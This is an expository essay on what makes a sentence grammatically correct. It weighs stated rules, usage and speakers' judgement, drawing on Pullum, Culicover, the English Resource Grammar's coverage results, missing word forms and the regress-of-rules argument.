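# Correct grammar and its sources: stated rules, usage statistics and speakers' judgement

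## What it means to call a sentence correct

Speakers of a language treat some sentences as correct and others as mistakes, usually without looking anything up. Linguists call a sentence grammatical when the forms and order of its words meet the requirements of the language, and they put an asterisk in front of one that fails. Linguists and philosophers of language disagree about where those requirements come from. Schoolbooks print some of them, but people made and noticed mistakes long before anyone wrote a grammar, and speakers of languages that no linguist has yet described make mistakes too.

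George W. Bush once asked, "Is our children learning?" English speakers understand the question but can also hear that something is wrong with it. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum explains in *Rules of Grammar* that it meets every requirement of English except that the verb has to agree with the subject noun. The question is therefore a mistake, but it is harder to say what standard it violates.

One answer is a stated rule, meaning a rule that somebody has put into words. School grammars include the rule that a plural subject takes a plural verb, and Bush broke it. Another answer is usage, which is what people say and write. English speakers say "are our children" far more often than "is our children". The standard might instead be speakers' judgement, in which case Bush's question is wrong because competent speakers judge it wrong. His question is wrong by all three standards, so it is easy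 to miss that they are competing answers.

Stated rules, usage statistics and speakers' judgements can all be evidence of what is correct, but there are arguments against treating any of them as the standard itself. According to these arguments, no set of stated rules captures the standard completely, nobody can determine it from how often people say things, and it is not simply whatever speakers judge it to be. Pullum, in *Theory, data, and the epistemology of syntax*, rejects on such grounds both the view that a theory of syntax should be tested only against recorded utterances and the view that it is about speakers' private feelings. He holds that its subject is a system of constraints that speakers grasp tacitly, without being able to state them.

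### Four neighbours of grammaticality

Most grammatical sentences also make sense, sound natural, follow a reasonably common pattern and are socially respectable, which is probably why people confuse the words for these properties. However, a sentence can have some of these properties without the others.

Meaning is the easiest property to separate from grammatical correctness. *Formalism, grammatical rules, and normativity* (Pullum, 2019) gives the example "I doubt whether that is not necessarily not untrue", which most people hear as well formed even though it has too many negations for them to work out what would make it true. Conversely, a frightened stranger who shouts "Me house go fire!" gets the message across with hardly any English grammar. Nonsense words separate the two properties more cleanly. A reader of "The gostak distims the doshes" does not know what a gostak is, but can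 work out that the doshes are distimmed by it.

A sentence is acceptable when it sounds right to a speaker who considers it. Acceptability is evidence that a sentence is grammatical, but an acceptable sentence can still be ungrammatical. Pullum imagines a writer who calls the Watergate conspiracy "a disaster from which" Richard Nixon's second term "was destined never to recover from". A reader may understand the sentence without noticing the extra *from*, in which case it sounds fine despite being ungrammatical.

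Hesitations show that wording can be common without being grammatical. Speakers stop and restart every day, as in "It's on the… umm… the sideboard". But Pullum (2017) points out in *The Usage Game* that "the umm the sideboard" does not become an English noun phrase however many people say it.

A writer can follow a prestigious rule in a prestigious publication and still produce doubtful English. *The Economist* tells its writers not to split infinitives, that is, not to put an adverb between *to* and its verb, although its style guide calls the ban pointless. In 2013 the magazine followed the rule and printed a sentence in which a Syrian opposition body had to "decide whether unconditionally to attend the Geneva talks". Pullum finds this grossly unnatural and is not sure that it is grammatical, though others may disagree.

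### Correct in which variety?

Prestige distorts people's thinking about correctness most when they compare varieties of a language. A variety is a dialect or standard form with its own norms, such as Standard English. A customer ordering a hot dog might say "I do not want any onions" or "I don't want no onions". The second sentence is incorrect in Standard English as a way of declining onions, but Pullum reckons that something like half a billion English speakers would ordinarily decline them that way. In their varieties, two negative words in a clause reinforce each other, a pattern linguists call negative concord. Standard Italian and standard Polish have it too.

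An old complaint about double negation is that it is illogical, because two negatives should cancel out. In *Linguistic Prescriptivism*, the philosophers Barber and Stainton cite the British usage writer Simon Heffer, who calls it an "offence against logic". They reply that if English worked like a formal proof system, "Jaime can't run" could mean that Jaime is able to not run, but nobody understands it that way. The rules of English, not logic alone, determine how *not* combines with *can*. Likewise, in a variety with negative concord, where two negatives express a single negation, the rules of that variety determine how *not* combines with *no*.

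Pullum finds the same situation in arithmetic, where social class is not at stake. Microsoft Excel and MATLAB evaluate 4^3^2 from the left and get 4,096 (4^3 = 64, and 64^2 = 4,096). Google and Wolfram Alpha evaluate it from the right and get 262,144 (3^2 = 9, and 4^9 = 262,144). A MATLAB user who types the expression without parentheses and expects 262,144 has made a definite error, but this does not show that MATLAB's convention is better or that anyone should look down on Google's.

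A sentence is always correct in a particular variety of a language. Some differences between varieties are tiny. Older British speakers may ask "Have you a pen?" where an American asks "Do you have a pen?", and neither is making an error. Speakers of a non-standard variety can still make mistakes by its norms, just as speakers of Standard English can.

### Normative and prescriptive

A grammarian who describes negative concord is therefore still describing a difference between right and wrong, but only within a variety. Many linguists dislike putting it that way, partly because their field has used "normative" to mean "prescriptive" for a century. Pullum distinguishes the two. He calls a statement normative if it is about what is correct or what ought to be, rather than what happens. He calls a judgement prescriptive if it presupposes that some people's language is culpably bad and is part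 of an effort to get them to improve it.

In this sense, any grammar worth having is normative. A foreign learner wants to know what it would be correct to say, and has no use for a list of native speakers' slips. A grammarian can meet that need without scolding anyone. For example, Pullum states that when an independent declarative clause in English opens with a negative phrase, the auxiliary verb must come before the subject. "At no time did he leave the room" is therefore correct and "At no time he left the room" is not. The rule separates correct sentences from incorrect ones, but linguists have to discover it from evidence, as they would any other fact about English, and they can get it wrong.

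In *Speech Acts* (1969), the philosopher John Searle distinguished regulative rules from constitutive ones. Regulative rules govern an activity that could exist without them. A marathon runner who knocks down a rival has broken a rule but is still running a marathon. Constitutive rules define the activity itself, so someone who pushes a knight six squares straight up the board is not playing chess. According to Pullum, the norms of grammar are constitutive, in that they make English the language it is, while prescriptivists treat them as regulative, as restrictions on how people may behave when they speak.

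The chess comparison is imperfect because Bush was still speaking English when he asked his question, whereas the illegal knight move is not a chess move at all. Pullum at least partly answers this objection, because he requires only approximate compliance. Competent speakers need to structure their utterances much as other speakers do, and he thinks it plausible that millions of slightly different systems of constraints coexist among them. On this view, the norms define English together, and a sentence can break one of them and still be recognisable as an attempt at English.

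### The dispute over prescriptivism

Barber and Stainton describe two kinds of charge behind linguists' hostility to prescriptive grammar. The first is that prescriptivists are ignorant of the facts. In the seventeenth century the poet John Dryden decided that ending a clause with a preposition was an error, although both he and Ben Jonson had done it. The philosopher Michael Dummett, in a guide for examination candidates, ruled out "The Chinese economy is growing at 20% a year", but Barber and Stainton say they have not met a native speaker who agrees with him. The second charge concerns the social effects of prescriptive rules. British spelling distinguishes the noun *practice* from the verb *practise*, although the word's position in the sentence always shows which it is. People who confuse the two spellings can still be turned down for a job or given a lower grade.

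The rule against using a possessive noun as the antecedent of a pronoun began as a milder remark by the American usage writer Wilson Follett, who said in 1966 that such a noun is "seldom" a good antecedent. Teachers turned the remark into a prohibition, and a Maryland schoolteacher later complained to the makers of the Scholastic Aptitude Test, the American college entrance examination, because they had treated a sentence beginning "Toni Morrison's genius enables her to create novels" as free of errors. The critic Louis Menand also took the rule seriously. As Pullum recounts, the linguist Arnold Zwicky then opened one of Menand's books and quickly found breaches of the rule. Menand replied in defence that rules of usage are "fundamentally arbitrary".

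Halpern (1997), in *A War That Never Ends*, also concedes for the prescriptivists that the laws of grammar may be arbitrary, but argues that arbitrary laws are just the ones that need enforcement. This argument has some merit where people need a common convention and would not otherwise converge on one. It fits the possessive rule badly, since careful writers regularly break that rule without causing confusion. The word order after "at no time" is about as arbitrary as a norm can be, yet native speakers keep to it without enforcement.

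Pullum describes two opposite errors about correctness, and thinks no sensible linguist endorses either. One is that the rules apply whatever English speakers do, which leaves unexplained why these are the rules of English and not of something else. The other is that anything a native speaker says is correct, which would mean that native speakers never make slips.

Barber and Stainton find no thesis that prescriptivists hold and their opponents reject, and they conclude that prescriptivism is a social practice. They try several definitions, but each covers too many people. If prescriptivists believe that there are norms for using language and that people should follow them, then everyone who objects to lying is a prescriptivist. If the norms concern only how one says a thing, as distinct from what one says, the definition still includes everyone who avoids slurs. If prescriptivists believe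 that norms make up the language itself, or its standard form, and that whoever fails to respect them is mistaken, the definition includes any linguist who has corrected a student's essay. Barber and Stainton propose the more neutral term "language norming" for any evaluation of language on normative grounds, and they defend some of it, including a shared spelling for a book with many contributors and the laws that protect French in Quebec. The reasons in such cases are practical or political, and have to be judged on their merits.

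Pullum (2018), in *The Perennial Difficulty of Defining What ‘Descriptive’ Means in Grammar*, reports a long argument with a colleague who thinks descriptive grammar is prescriptive grammar in disguise. The colleague observes that grammarians call sentences "bad", and Pullum answers that people call eggs bad without blaming them. The colleague also says that foreign learners will take "add *s* to the verb after a third-person singular subject" as an instruction. Pullum replies that a man who shows a visitor the plans of his summerhouse has not told the visitor to build one like it. Millions of English speakers never add the *s*, but nobody can say how their dialect differs from Standard English without first describing the Standard English norm.

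The replies seem logically sound, but they do less to address Barber and Stainton's worry that a dictionary intended only to describe may still lower the standing of the varieties it leaves out or labels as non-standard.

### What "Fetch quickly it" does and does not imply

A linguist might put an asterisk in front of "Fetch quickly it" to mark it as ungrammatical, since English has "Fetch it quickly". According to Pullum, this does not imply that nobody has ever said it, that nobody ever will, or even that the words are improbable. A class of beginners might say them every morning.

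Calling a sentence incorrect does not imply that people ought not to say it. An actor whose script gives a foreign character the line "Fetch quickly it" ought to say it exactly as written. During a minute's silence at a funeral, people ought not to say "Fetch quickly it", but the correct version, "Fetch it quickly", would be no better.

This last denial is the surprising one, because "incorrect" sounds like advice. Demski's *Learning Normativity*, an essay on how AI systems might learn human norms, defines normativity as "correct behavior" and immediately connects it with the word "should". If calling a sentence ungrammatical is normative, some kind of "should" ought to remain. Pullum offers a conditional one, that nobody should say "Fetch quickly it" if they want to pass for someone speaking English in the usual way.

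This is very different from a moral "should". Pullum takes morality to be universal, so that torturing a child is wrong everywhere, whereas none of the world's roughly 7,000 languages is more correct than another. He also denies that the "should" is one of self-interest, since many people live for decades in a second language they speak very badly and still get what they want. He adds that infants have all their needs met before they can talk, and that adults start making demands on them once they can. The argument from infants is a little hasty, since a five-year-old may gain from speaking well even if a baby doesn't need to. But the second-language speakers do show that people can communicate successfully despite a great deal of bad grammar.

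Noam Chomsky takes a grammar to be a system in the individual speaker's mind. In 1986 he imagined a speaker called Jones and observed that the rules of Jones's language "entail nothing about what Jones ought to do". They would still be his rules even if he had some reason to break them. *Having Linguistic Rules and Knowing Linguistic Facts* similarly distinguishes having rules from following them. Chomsky also denied that grammar is normative at all. Pullum accepts the observation about Jones but rejects that conclusion, so he has to explain how something can be a norm without entailing anything about what people ought to do.

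He takes it from the philosopher Alan Millar's *Understanding People* (2004). On Millar's view, taking part in a practice commits a person to following its rules, and the person can discharge that commitment either by complying or by withdrawing from the practice. One ought not to carry on with the practice without following its rules. This does not create a plain duty to follow them, because it may be better to stop. For example, certain ethnic slurs are established terms for certain groups, but it does not follow that anyone ought to use them. The philosopher Ruth Millikan makes a very similar point about chess, whose rules determine what would count as continuing the game but leave a player free to quit.

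A practice of this kind does not need written rules. The person who answers the phone speaks first, and the caller normally ends the conversation, although nobody made this a rule.

Millar argues that rules nobody has to obey are still useful, because knowing how people are supposed to act often lets us understand what they are doing and guess what they will do next. For example, somebody who hears "Can we…" expects a yes-or-no question. People can also rely on a norm while deliberately breaking it. In Pullum's example, a prisoner forced by a dictatorship to draft a confession plants small grammatical errors in it so that readers at home will realise he wrote it under duress.

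### When is it a mistake?

Millar allows a speaker to discharge the commitment by withdrawing from the practice, which raises a difficulty. If a speaker can always do this, perhaps every apparent error is a momentary withdrawal and nobody ever makes a mistake. But Bush presumably did make a mistake, while the actor and the prisoner did not, so there must be some difference between his case and theirs.

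Reiland (2021), in *Linguistic Mistakes*, addresses this problem for word meanings rather than syntax, but much of his account carries over to syntax. He begins by separating linguistic mistakes from factual ones. Someone who says that the German logician Gottlob Frege was British has said something false in correct English. Questions, commands and exclamations such as "Ouch!" cannot be false, but speakers can still misuse them. In his clearest case, a traveller to Tallinn learns the Estonian for "hello" and "goodbye", mixes them up, and greets her hosts with "Nägemist!", which means "goodbye". She has misused the word without asserting anything true or false.

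Some philosophers doubt even this. Daniel Whiting suggests that a person who uses a word in a deviant way may be speaking a different language or a variant of the usual one, or may have introduced an innovation. Reiland allows that something like this might be true of a person who parrots an Estonian sentence without any idea what it means, since that person is not yet trying to speak Estonian. The traveller, however, is trying to speak the language, and when her hosts correct her she will change what she says rather than claim to be speaking a new dialect.

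Akeel Bilgrami has a subtler objection. He grants that the speaker has gone wrong, but only relative to her wish to be understood by talking as others do, and that wish lies outside language. Reiland answers that she must intend to use the word with its Estonian meaning, because otherwise she would not be speaking Estonian at all. He admits that this answer assumes languages are public and their words already have meanings before a speaker uses them. Donald Davidson held that speakers give their words meaning on each occasion, and on that view no mistake is distinctively linguistic. Much of the disagreement seems to depend on which view of language one accepts.

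Slips of the tongue complicate the analogy between words and grammar. According to Millar, a man who means to say "beech" and says "oak" has misused "oak". Reiland disagrees, because the man never tried to use that word with its meaning. Whichever view is right about words, syntax seems different. The sequence "Is our children learning?" violates the norm of agreement whether Bush chose the verb or said it by accident. It therefore helps to distinguish whether a sentence is grammatical, which depends on the variety, from whether a speaker made a mistake, which also depends on which variety, if any, the speaker was trying to use. The actor with the foreign part utters an ungrammatical sentence but makes no mistake. A woman who grew up with negative concord and tells the hot-dog seller "I don't want no onions" has uttered a grammatical sentence of her own variety, but a student who writes the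 same words in an examination on Standard English, believing them to be Standard English, has made a mistake.

Reiland claims only that the norms of correctness resemble those of law, etiquette and games. Someone may break such a rule and have no reason to regret it.

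## Why written grammars leave cases out

Most people can state the rule that Bush broke, which is that a verb agrees with its subject in number. If any stated rule captures what English speakers treat as correct, this one should. But it gives the wrong form for "I walk", because *I* is singular and *walk* is the form that goes with *they*. J. C. Nesfield's school grammar of 1900, which Pullum quotes, fixes this by making the verb depend on the subject's person as well as its number. (The speaker is the first person, the addressee the second, and everyone and everything else the third.) The rule also has to exempt forms such as *can* and *walked*, which stay the same with every subject. With these simple changes, it covers the great majority of sentences.

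Later repairs complicate the rule more. "The committee are divided" is ordinary British English, although most Americans would write *is*. A grammarian of British English can let nouns for groups take a plural verb when the speaker is thinking of the members. But then the form of the subject no longer determines the form of the verb, and the rule differs between varieties of English. The noun also has to count as plural when choosing the verb but singular when choosing between *this* and *these*, since even British speakers say "this committee" and never "these committee".

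"A number of people are waiting" raises a different problem, because the main noun of the subject seems to be *number*, which is singular. One solution is to treat "a number of" as a unit, rather like *several*, so that *people* becomes the main noun. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* (2002), by Rodney Huddleston and Pullum, rejects that analysis, as the linguist Peter Culicover notes in a review. It treats "of people" as a phrase that depends on *number*. The agreement rule then needs a list of nouns, including *number* and *lot*, that allow the verb to agree with the noun after *of*. The rule must also exclude "the number of", which takes a singular verb, as in "The number of people waiting is growing."

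If a grammarian lets meaning decide whether *committee* takes a singular or plural verb, the same rule will give the wrong verb in "More than one student is absent." The subject means at least two students, but the verb is singular, apparently because "one student" is singular in form.

In "There are two people at the door", the verb agrees with "two people", although many grammarians take *there* to be the subject. In conversation, many people say "There's two people at the door", including people who would never write "There is two people". Speakers sometimes make mistakes in agreement, so the popularity of "there's two" does not show that it is correct. A grammarian could call it a mistake, or say that *there's* has become a fixed expression in informal Standard English. Under the second analysis, agreement depends on how formal the speech is and whether the speaker contracts the verb.

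Sometimes more than one form is correct. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues, 2025) gives "sand and gravel" as a subject that can take either *has* or *have*. A rule can easily accommodate this by permitting both forms.

Cases where no form seems right are harder to handle. Pullum takes an example from the linguist Charles Fillmore, who asked in 1972 how to complete "Either I or my brother ___ responsible". *Am* does not suit *my brother*, *is* does not suit *I*, and *are* does not suit *either*. Pullum calls this a quandary. The discomfort suggests that English speakers have no convention for this case, so a usage guide that tells writers to match the verb to the nearer noun would be supplying one. Most people would probably avoid the problem by saying "Either I'm responsible or my brother is".

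### Four things a leak could mean

The linguist Edward Sapir wrote in *Language* (1921) that "all grammars leak". People often quote this as a remark about grammar books, but Sapir had just observed that no language is perfectly consistent, so he seems to have meant the patterns of languages themselves. When a written grammar leaves a case out, there are at least four possible explanations:

- Nobody has written the missing rule yet.
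- Speakers follow a rule that they cannot state.
- No finite system of rules could cover the whole language.
- There is no fact about which form is correct, so there is nothing for a rule to state.

These claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences. If a rule is merely unwritten, grammarians can add it with more work. If speakers cannot state their own rules, linguists may still be able to. A complete grammar would be impossible in principle only if the claim about finite systems were true, and the examples of agreement do not establish that claim.

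### How far the largest grammars have got

The Cambridge Grammar has 1,842 pages and more than 15,000 example sentences. Culicover noticed only a few points that he thought it had missed, and he almost always found them elsewhere in the book. He agreed with well over 99 per cent of its judgements about what speakers can say and what their sentences mean. But it describes only one idealised standard variety, and even at this length it cannot list everything that English speakers cannot say. Culicover suggests that a grammar should ideally state what is possible and omit what is impossible. Readers then have to work out a good deal for themselves. Reynolds, Arora and Schneider had to resolve uncertainties of their own when they tried to label real text by the book's categories in *Unified Syntactic Annotation of English in the CGEL Framework* (2023).

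A reader can fill small gaps in a book without noticing them, but a computer cannot, so writing a grammar as a program is a stricter test of whether its rules are complete. One such program is the English Resource Grammar, which linguists have written by hand over about thirty years. Zamaraeva and colleagues describe it as the formal grammar with the widest coverage of naturally occurring text in any language. The program returns one or more structures for a sentence, or nothing. Its designers intend it to return nothing when the sentence is impossible in English.

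Dan Flickinger, the grammar's main developer, described its state in July 2024 in *Implementing a theory at scale*. It had 300 syntactic constructions and a dictionary of 45,000 entries, which the developers had sorted into 1,400 types by grammatical behaviour. It found a structure for 1,911 of 1,993 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, or 95.9 per cent. It analysed all 58 sentences of up to five words, but only 31 of the 41 sentences with 41 to 45 words. Zamaraeva and colleagues cite the documentation for the 2025 release, which puts coverage at 94 per cent of reasonably well-edited English.

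Flickinger also ran the program on the Cambridge Grammar's own examples. It found structures for 13,405 of the 14,150 well-formed ones, or 94.7 per cent. That rate is slightly lower than for the newspaper, although the examples average only eight words and the newspaper sentences more than twenty. It is probably lower because Huddleston and Pullum chose many of their examples to illustrate unusual patterns. The program had no analysis for the pattern of "The harder the task, the more she relished it", or for commands with a subject, such as "Nobody move." It also could not handle "I gave $10 to Kim and $5 to Pat", where the listener has to supply *gave* a second time.

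The program and the Cambridge Grammar each omit patterns that the other covers. Flickinger lists some that only the program covers, such as "The best thing to do is buy a new bicycle", in which *buy* follows *is* without *to*. He estimates that this pattern occurs about once in 3,000 sentences of a large corpus of American English. The book also omits some facts about words that modify other modifiers. English has "much more important" and "not very much more important", but not "very more important".

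Grammarians probably keep finding new omissions because so many constructions are rare. Flickinger counted how often each of the 300 constructions occurred in a collection of about 114,000 analysed sentences. The most common, which joins a word to the phrase that completes it, occurred 557,081 times. Thirty occurred fewer than ten times each, including one for naming years, as in "January eleventh, two thousand three", which occurred twice. A grammarian can therefore describe the grammar of most of a newspaper fairly quickly and still have many rare constructions left to find.

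These percentages may overstate how well the program does on text its developers have never worked with, because they analyse much of the same text again for each release. Finding some structure for a sentence is also easier than finding the correct one. *Revisiting Supertagging for Faster HPSG Parsing* (2023) reports that, out of 105,155 sentences, the 2023 release found some structure for 96.96 per cent and the correct structure for 93.77 per cent. The sentences came from emails and telephone conversations as well as edited prose.

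Coverage also measures only half of what early generative grammarians set out to achieve. A generative grammar is a finite formal system that defines the whole set of sentences of a language. Nerbonne's *Vaulting Ambition* recalls that the aim was to define all and only the grammatical structures. A program that accepted every string of words would have perfect coverage but be worthless as a grammar. Real programs have a milder form of this problem, finding far more structures than any reader does. Nerbonne cites a hand-built grammar of Dutch that assigns an average of over 4,000 readings to a twenty-word sentence. Steven Abney found similar ambiguity in an English sentence by the philosopher W. V. Quine about how organisms "might conceivably end up discoursing of abstract objects as we do". The syntax allows *might* to be a noun and *objects* to be a verb. Computational linguists tried to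 exclude such readings with stricter rules, but generally gave up because people use language flexibly enough to need the looser ones. They turned to statistics to select the most likely reading.

### The reply that the science is unfinished

A linguist can reasonably say that these results show an unfinished science. Physics is incomplete too, but nobody concludes that the physical world has no laws. Flickinger's list of omissions supports this reply, since he can describe each missing pattern clearly and plans to add several of them to the program. Nerbonne adds that the work has gone slowly partly because most generative grammarians narrowed their attention to what they call core grammar, and few now aim at a comprehensive description. That shortage of people may be enough to explain why the work is unfinished.

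Culicover takes the reply to its limit by imagining that Huddleston and Pullum had unlimited money and assistants, and wrote down everything they knew about English on 1 January 2003. The result, which he calls GODZILLA-CGEL, would contain every word in their vocabularies, every construction with its meaning, and even the frequencies of doubtful patterns. Culicover thinks they could finish it. A speaker knows a finite number of words on a given date. Constructions are rather like words made of several parts, and he sees no reason why there should be infinitely many. A computer using the finished grammar could analyse any sentence of English and reject any string that was not one.

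This is a plausibility argument, since Culicover assumes at each step that the list in question ends. He also supposes that all the assistants happen to have exactly the same knowledge of English as the two authors, so that they never disagree about an example. This second assumption is reasonable for his purpose, which is to ask what a speaker knows, but it removes some of the cases that make grammars hard to complete. The finished book would describe the English of a few like-minded people on one day, and where other speakers of Standard English disagreed with them, it would not show who was right.

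### Rules that speakers cannot state

Culicover also gives some of the best evidence that speakers follow rules they cannot state. English has several verbs that mean "become", and each goes with only some adjectives. Speakers say that people get mad, fall asleep, turn nasty and grow silent, but not that they fall alive or grow open. Culicover tabulated seven of these verbs against a long list of adjectives and found that his own judgements, the Cambridge Grammar's and those of the native speakers he consulted agreed very closely. These people had learned English from different parents and teachers, and no school had taught them which pairings were acceptable.

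The word *enough* is just as intricate. It can go before or after a noun, as in "enough soldiers" and the old-fashioned "soldiers enough", but it has to follow an adjective, as in "tall enough". Speakers can say "quite enough soldiers", but not "soldiers quite enough". With an adjective, *quite* has to come first, as in "quite tall enough". Speakers would notice a mistake in any of this, though few could explain the rules.

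Pullum thinks this is the normal situation, because most constraints of syntax involve categories that speakers don't consciously know. This may also explain why prescriptive rules are so popular. Anyone can check whether a sentence ends with a preposition, even though the ban on doing so is a poor guide to how people write. However, someone else may be able to state a rule that speakers cannot, as Culicover did by printing a finite table.

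### Infinitely long sentences

The claim that no finite system could cover a language needs an argument of its own. It is not enough that English has no longest sentence. If a rule allows a speaker to join two sentences with *and* to make a third, the speaker can apply it again to the result, so a single short rule already yields sentences of every finite length. (The regress of rules, on which applying any rule correctly would require a further rule, is a separate difficulty, since it would arise even for a grammar with no omissions.)

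D. Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal gave a much more radical argument in *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984). They held that sentences can be infinitely long. Suppose that all the sentences of English form a set. Suppose also that for any collection of two or more of them, even an infinite one, another sentence joins exactly those sentences with *and*. Different collections yield different sentences, so there must be at least as many sentences as collections. But the mathematician Georg Cantor proved that every set has more subsets than members, and for an infinite set this is true even if subsets with fewer than two members are left out. The two suppositions therefore contradict each other. Langendoen and Postal kept the second and concluded that English has too many sentences to form a set. A generative grammar builds each sentence in a finite number of steps, so it could not produce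 them all.

The argument is valid, but it depends on allowing infinite sentences. If all sentences are finite, a speaker can join only finitely many of them at a time. An infinite list of finite sentences has no more finite subsets than it has members, so the contradiction disappears. Langendoen and Postal thought that any limit on length, including a limit to finite length, would be an arbitrary addition to the grammar. Their critics can answer that linguists ordinarily use "sentence" to mean a finite string, and that nobody could utter an infinite one or judge whether it was correct. This answer seems right to me as far as evidence goes, because it is hard to see how observing English speakers could support infinite sentences. In 2010, Pullum and Barbara Scholz argued that linguists had not even established that English has infinitely many finite sentences.

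Even if Langendoen and Postal's argument were right, it would not rule out a finite grammar. They argued only against grammars that build sentences step by step. A grammar could instead be a finite list of conditions that sentences must satisfy, and such a list can apply to sentences of any length. Postal and David Johnson had already proposed a grammar of this kind in 1980.

### Building sentences or constraining them

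Pullum also prefers grammars of that kind, for reasons unrelated to infinite sentences. A typical generative grammar contains the formula PP → P NP. Pullum first points out that this formula only permits a step in building a sentence, replacing the symbol PP with the symbols P NP, though most people read it as stating that a preposition phrase consists of a preposition followed by a noun phrase. Another formula might replace PP with something else, and a further operation might move the preposition to the end of the phrase or delete the phrase. One therefore cannot conclude anything about English preposition phrases without knowing the whole grammar, and the whole grammar only defines a set of sentences.

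The logician Emil Post devised systems of this type in the early 1920s to make proofs in logic fully mechanical. Logicians need a fixed list of symbols and a sharp boundary between formulas and everything else. Pullum argues that both features suit natural languages badly. A generative grammar assigns no properties to a string outside its set, so "Is our children learning?" has the same status as a random jumble of words, although speakers find it much less bad. English speakers also recognise the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's example "Pirots karulize elatically" as a grammatical sentence, but a generative grammar cannot produce it unless its fixed list of words includes the three invented ones.

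In the alternative that Pullum recommends, each rule is a statement that is true or false of a sentence's structure. Linguists draw that structure as a tree, whose branching points, called nodes, stand for phrases and words. The constraint that every preposition phrase has a preposition as its head, or main word, looks like this:

∀x[PP(x) → ∃y[Head(x, y) ∧ P(y)]]

One constraint is that every preposition phrase has a preposition as its head. A sentence is fully grammatical if its tree satisfies every constraint in the grammar. Bush's question violates only agreement constraints, so it is only slightly ungrammatical. Carnap's sentence violates none, because no constraint of English prevents *pirot* from being a noun.

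Quandaries also make sense on this view. Pullum supposes that *am* requires a first-person singular subject, *is* requires a third-person singular one, and *are* requires a subject that is neither. The grammar does not specify the person of "either I or my brother", so none of the three verbs satisfies every constraint. Bush's question breaks a constraint too, but he could have satisfied it by saying *are*. A generative grammar can only admit or exclude each of the three versions, and either way it cannot represent the conflict between them.

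Pullum's case is strong, though generative grammarians have some replies. In the 1960s, Chomsky proposed ways of grading deviant sentences by comparing them with the sentences a grammar does generate. A grammarian could also add a formula that admits any pronounceable string as a noun. Pullum grants that simple constraints on trees can define the same sets of sentences as a familiar class of generative grammars, so his alternative has no advantage in which sentences it can admit. Counting broken constraints also does not necessarily measure how bad a sentence sounds, because one serious violation may be worse than two trivial ones.

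According to Pullum, it would be useless to know only part of a generative grammar, whereas a constraint can be true of English whatever else the grammarian has missed. A grammar that lacks a formula for building sentences usually rejects something correct, much as the English Resource Grammar assigns no structure to "Nobody move", while a grammar that lacks a constraint tends to accept something incorrect.

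### Words with a missing form

Single words provide better examples of cases with no correct answer than the agreement quandary, which might seem too contrived. Standard English has *isn't* and *aren't* but no settled contraction of *am not*. Speakers in Scotland and Ireland ask "Amn't I?", which is correct in their varieties. Most other speakers find *amn't* impossible and ask "Aren't I?", even though *are* does not otherwise go with *I*. "Aren't I?" is another exception to the agreement rule, and it fills only part of the gap, because "I aren't" is not Standard English.

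Russian has dozens of verbs with no accepted form for "I" in the present or future. The best known is *pobedit'*, "to win". By analogy with other verbs, "I will win" should be *pobezhu* or *pobezhdu*, but Russian speakers reject both and say something like "I will gain a victory". The meaning is ordinary, and the verb's other forms are common.

Linguists disagree about why such gaps exist. Adam Albright studied Spanish verbs such as *abolir*, "to abolish", for which traditional grammars list several missing forms. He asked speakers to produce the forms and linked their uncertainty to how rare a verb was and how hard it was to predict whether its stem would change. On this account, a gap is an extreme case of not knowing which pattern to apply. Andrea Sims, who worked on Russian and Greek, argues that uncertainty alone does not explain why gaps persist. Speakers may learn the gap itself by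 noticing that a form hardly ever occurs where they would expect it, so the gap can remain after its original cause is gone.

Kyle Gorman and Charles Yang attribute gaps to a limit on how many exceptions a learner will tolerate. In Yang's theory, a child adopts a general rule for N words only if no more than N divided by the natural logarithm of N are exceptions. For 100 words, the limit is about 21. If two patterns compete and each has too many exceptions, neither becomes the general rule, and the child has to hear each word's form to learn it. A speaker who has never heard the form for "I will win" then has no rule for producing it.

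If Sims is right, Russian speakers have learned that *pobedit'* lacks this form, and a grammarian can record that like any other irregularity. If the form is missing because no pattern became general, speakers have learned nothing about the case. The grammarian can still report that neither candidate is correct, but this describes a case that the rules of Russian don't cover, not another rule that speakers follow.

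The comparison with unfinished science therefore works better for missing constructions than for missing forms. The developers of the English Resource Grammar will probably find an analysis for "Nobody move." But researchers will not find an accepted Russian form for "I will win" while speakers reject every candidate, and a grammar that printed one would be less accurate than a grammar that left the space blank.

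## Why neither a stated rule nor past use fixes the next case

Suppose grammarians printed a complete grammar of Standard English. Anyone who wanted to know whether a new sentence was correct would still have to apply the book to it, and could do so well or badly. Philosophers have argued from this that correctness cannot come entirely from stated rules, however many there are. In a related argument, they conclude that even a perfect record of everything ever said in English would not determine what is correct in the next sentence. Philosophers developed both arguments while thinking mostly about logic, arithmetic and the meanings of words, so the arguments need some adapting to grammar.

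### The regress of rules

A learner of English writes "The box of matches are empty." Her teacher reminds her that a verb agrees with its subject, and she answers that *matches* is plural. The teacher explains that the verb must agree with the main noun of the subject, which is *box*. If the learner asks how to find the main noun, the teacher can say that the rest of the phrase modifies it, and the learner may misunderstand "modifies". Real lessons don't go on like this for long, because learners catch on. The regress argument is about what would follow if catching on always meant learning another stated rule.

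1. Assume that whatever people do correctly is correct because it accords with a stated rule.
2. People can apply a stated rule correctly or incorrectly.
3. A correct application must therefore accord with a further stated rule about how to apply the original one.
4. People can apply the further rule correctly or incorrectly too, so they need yet another, and so on without end.
5. But people have stated only finitely many rules.

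If a rule could be applied correctly only when a further rule made the application correct, nobody would ever have applied a rule correctly. The learner does apply one correctly when she changes *are* to *is*, so at some point people apply a rule correctly without a further rule.

This argument does not rule out a complete grammar, a finite book that describes every correct sentence of English. But the book could not be the only source of correctness, because its readers would have to know how to use it, and they could not learn all of that from more books.

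The best-known version of the regress is a humorous dialogue about logic, Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts A, that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and B, that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other, and challenges Achilles to make it do so by logic. Achilles asks it to grant C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants C but still does not accept Z, so Achilles needs it to grant D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Months later Achilles is still writing down steps, and the Tortoise counts a thousand and one so far, with several million to come.

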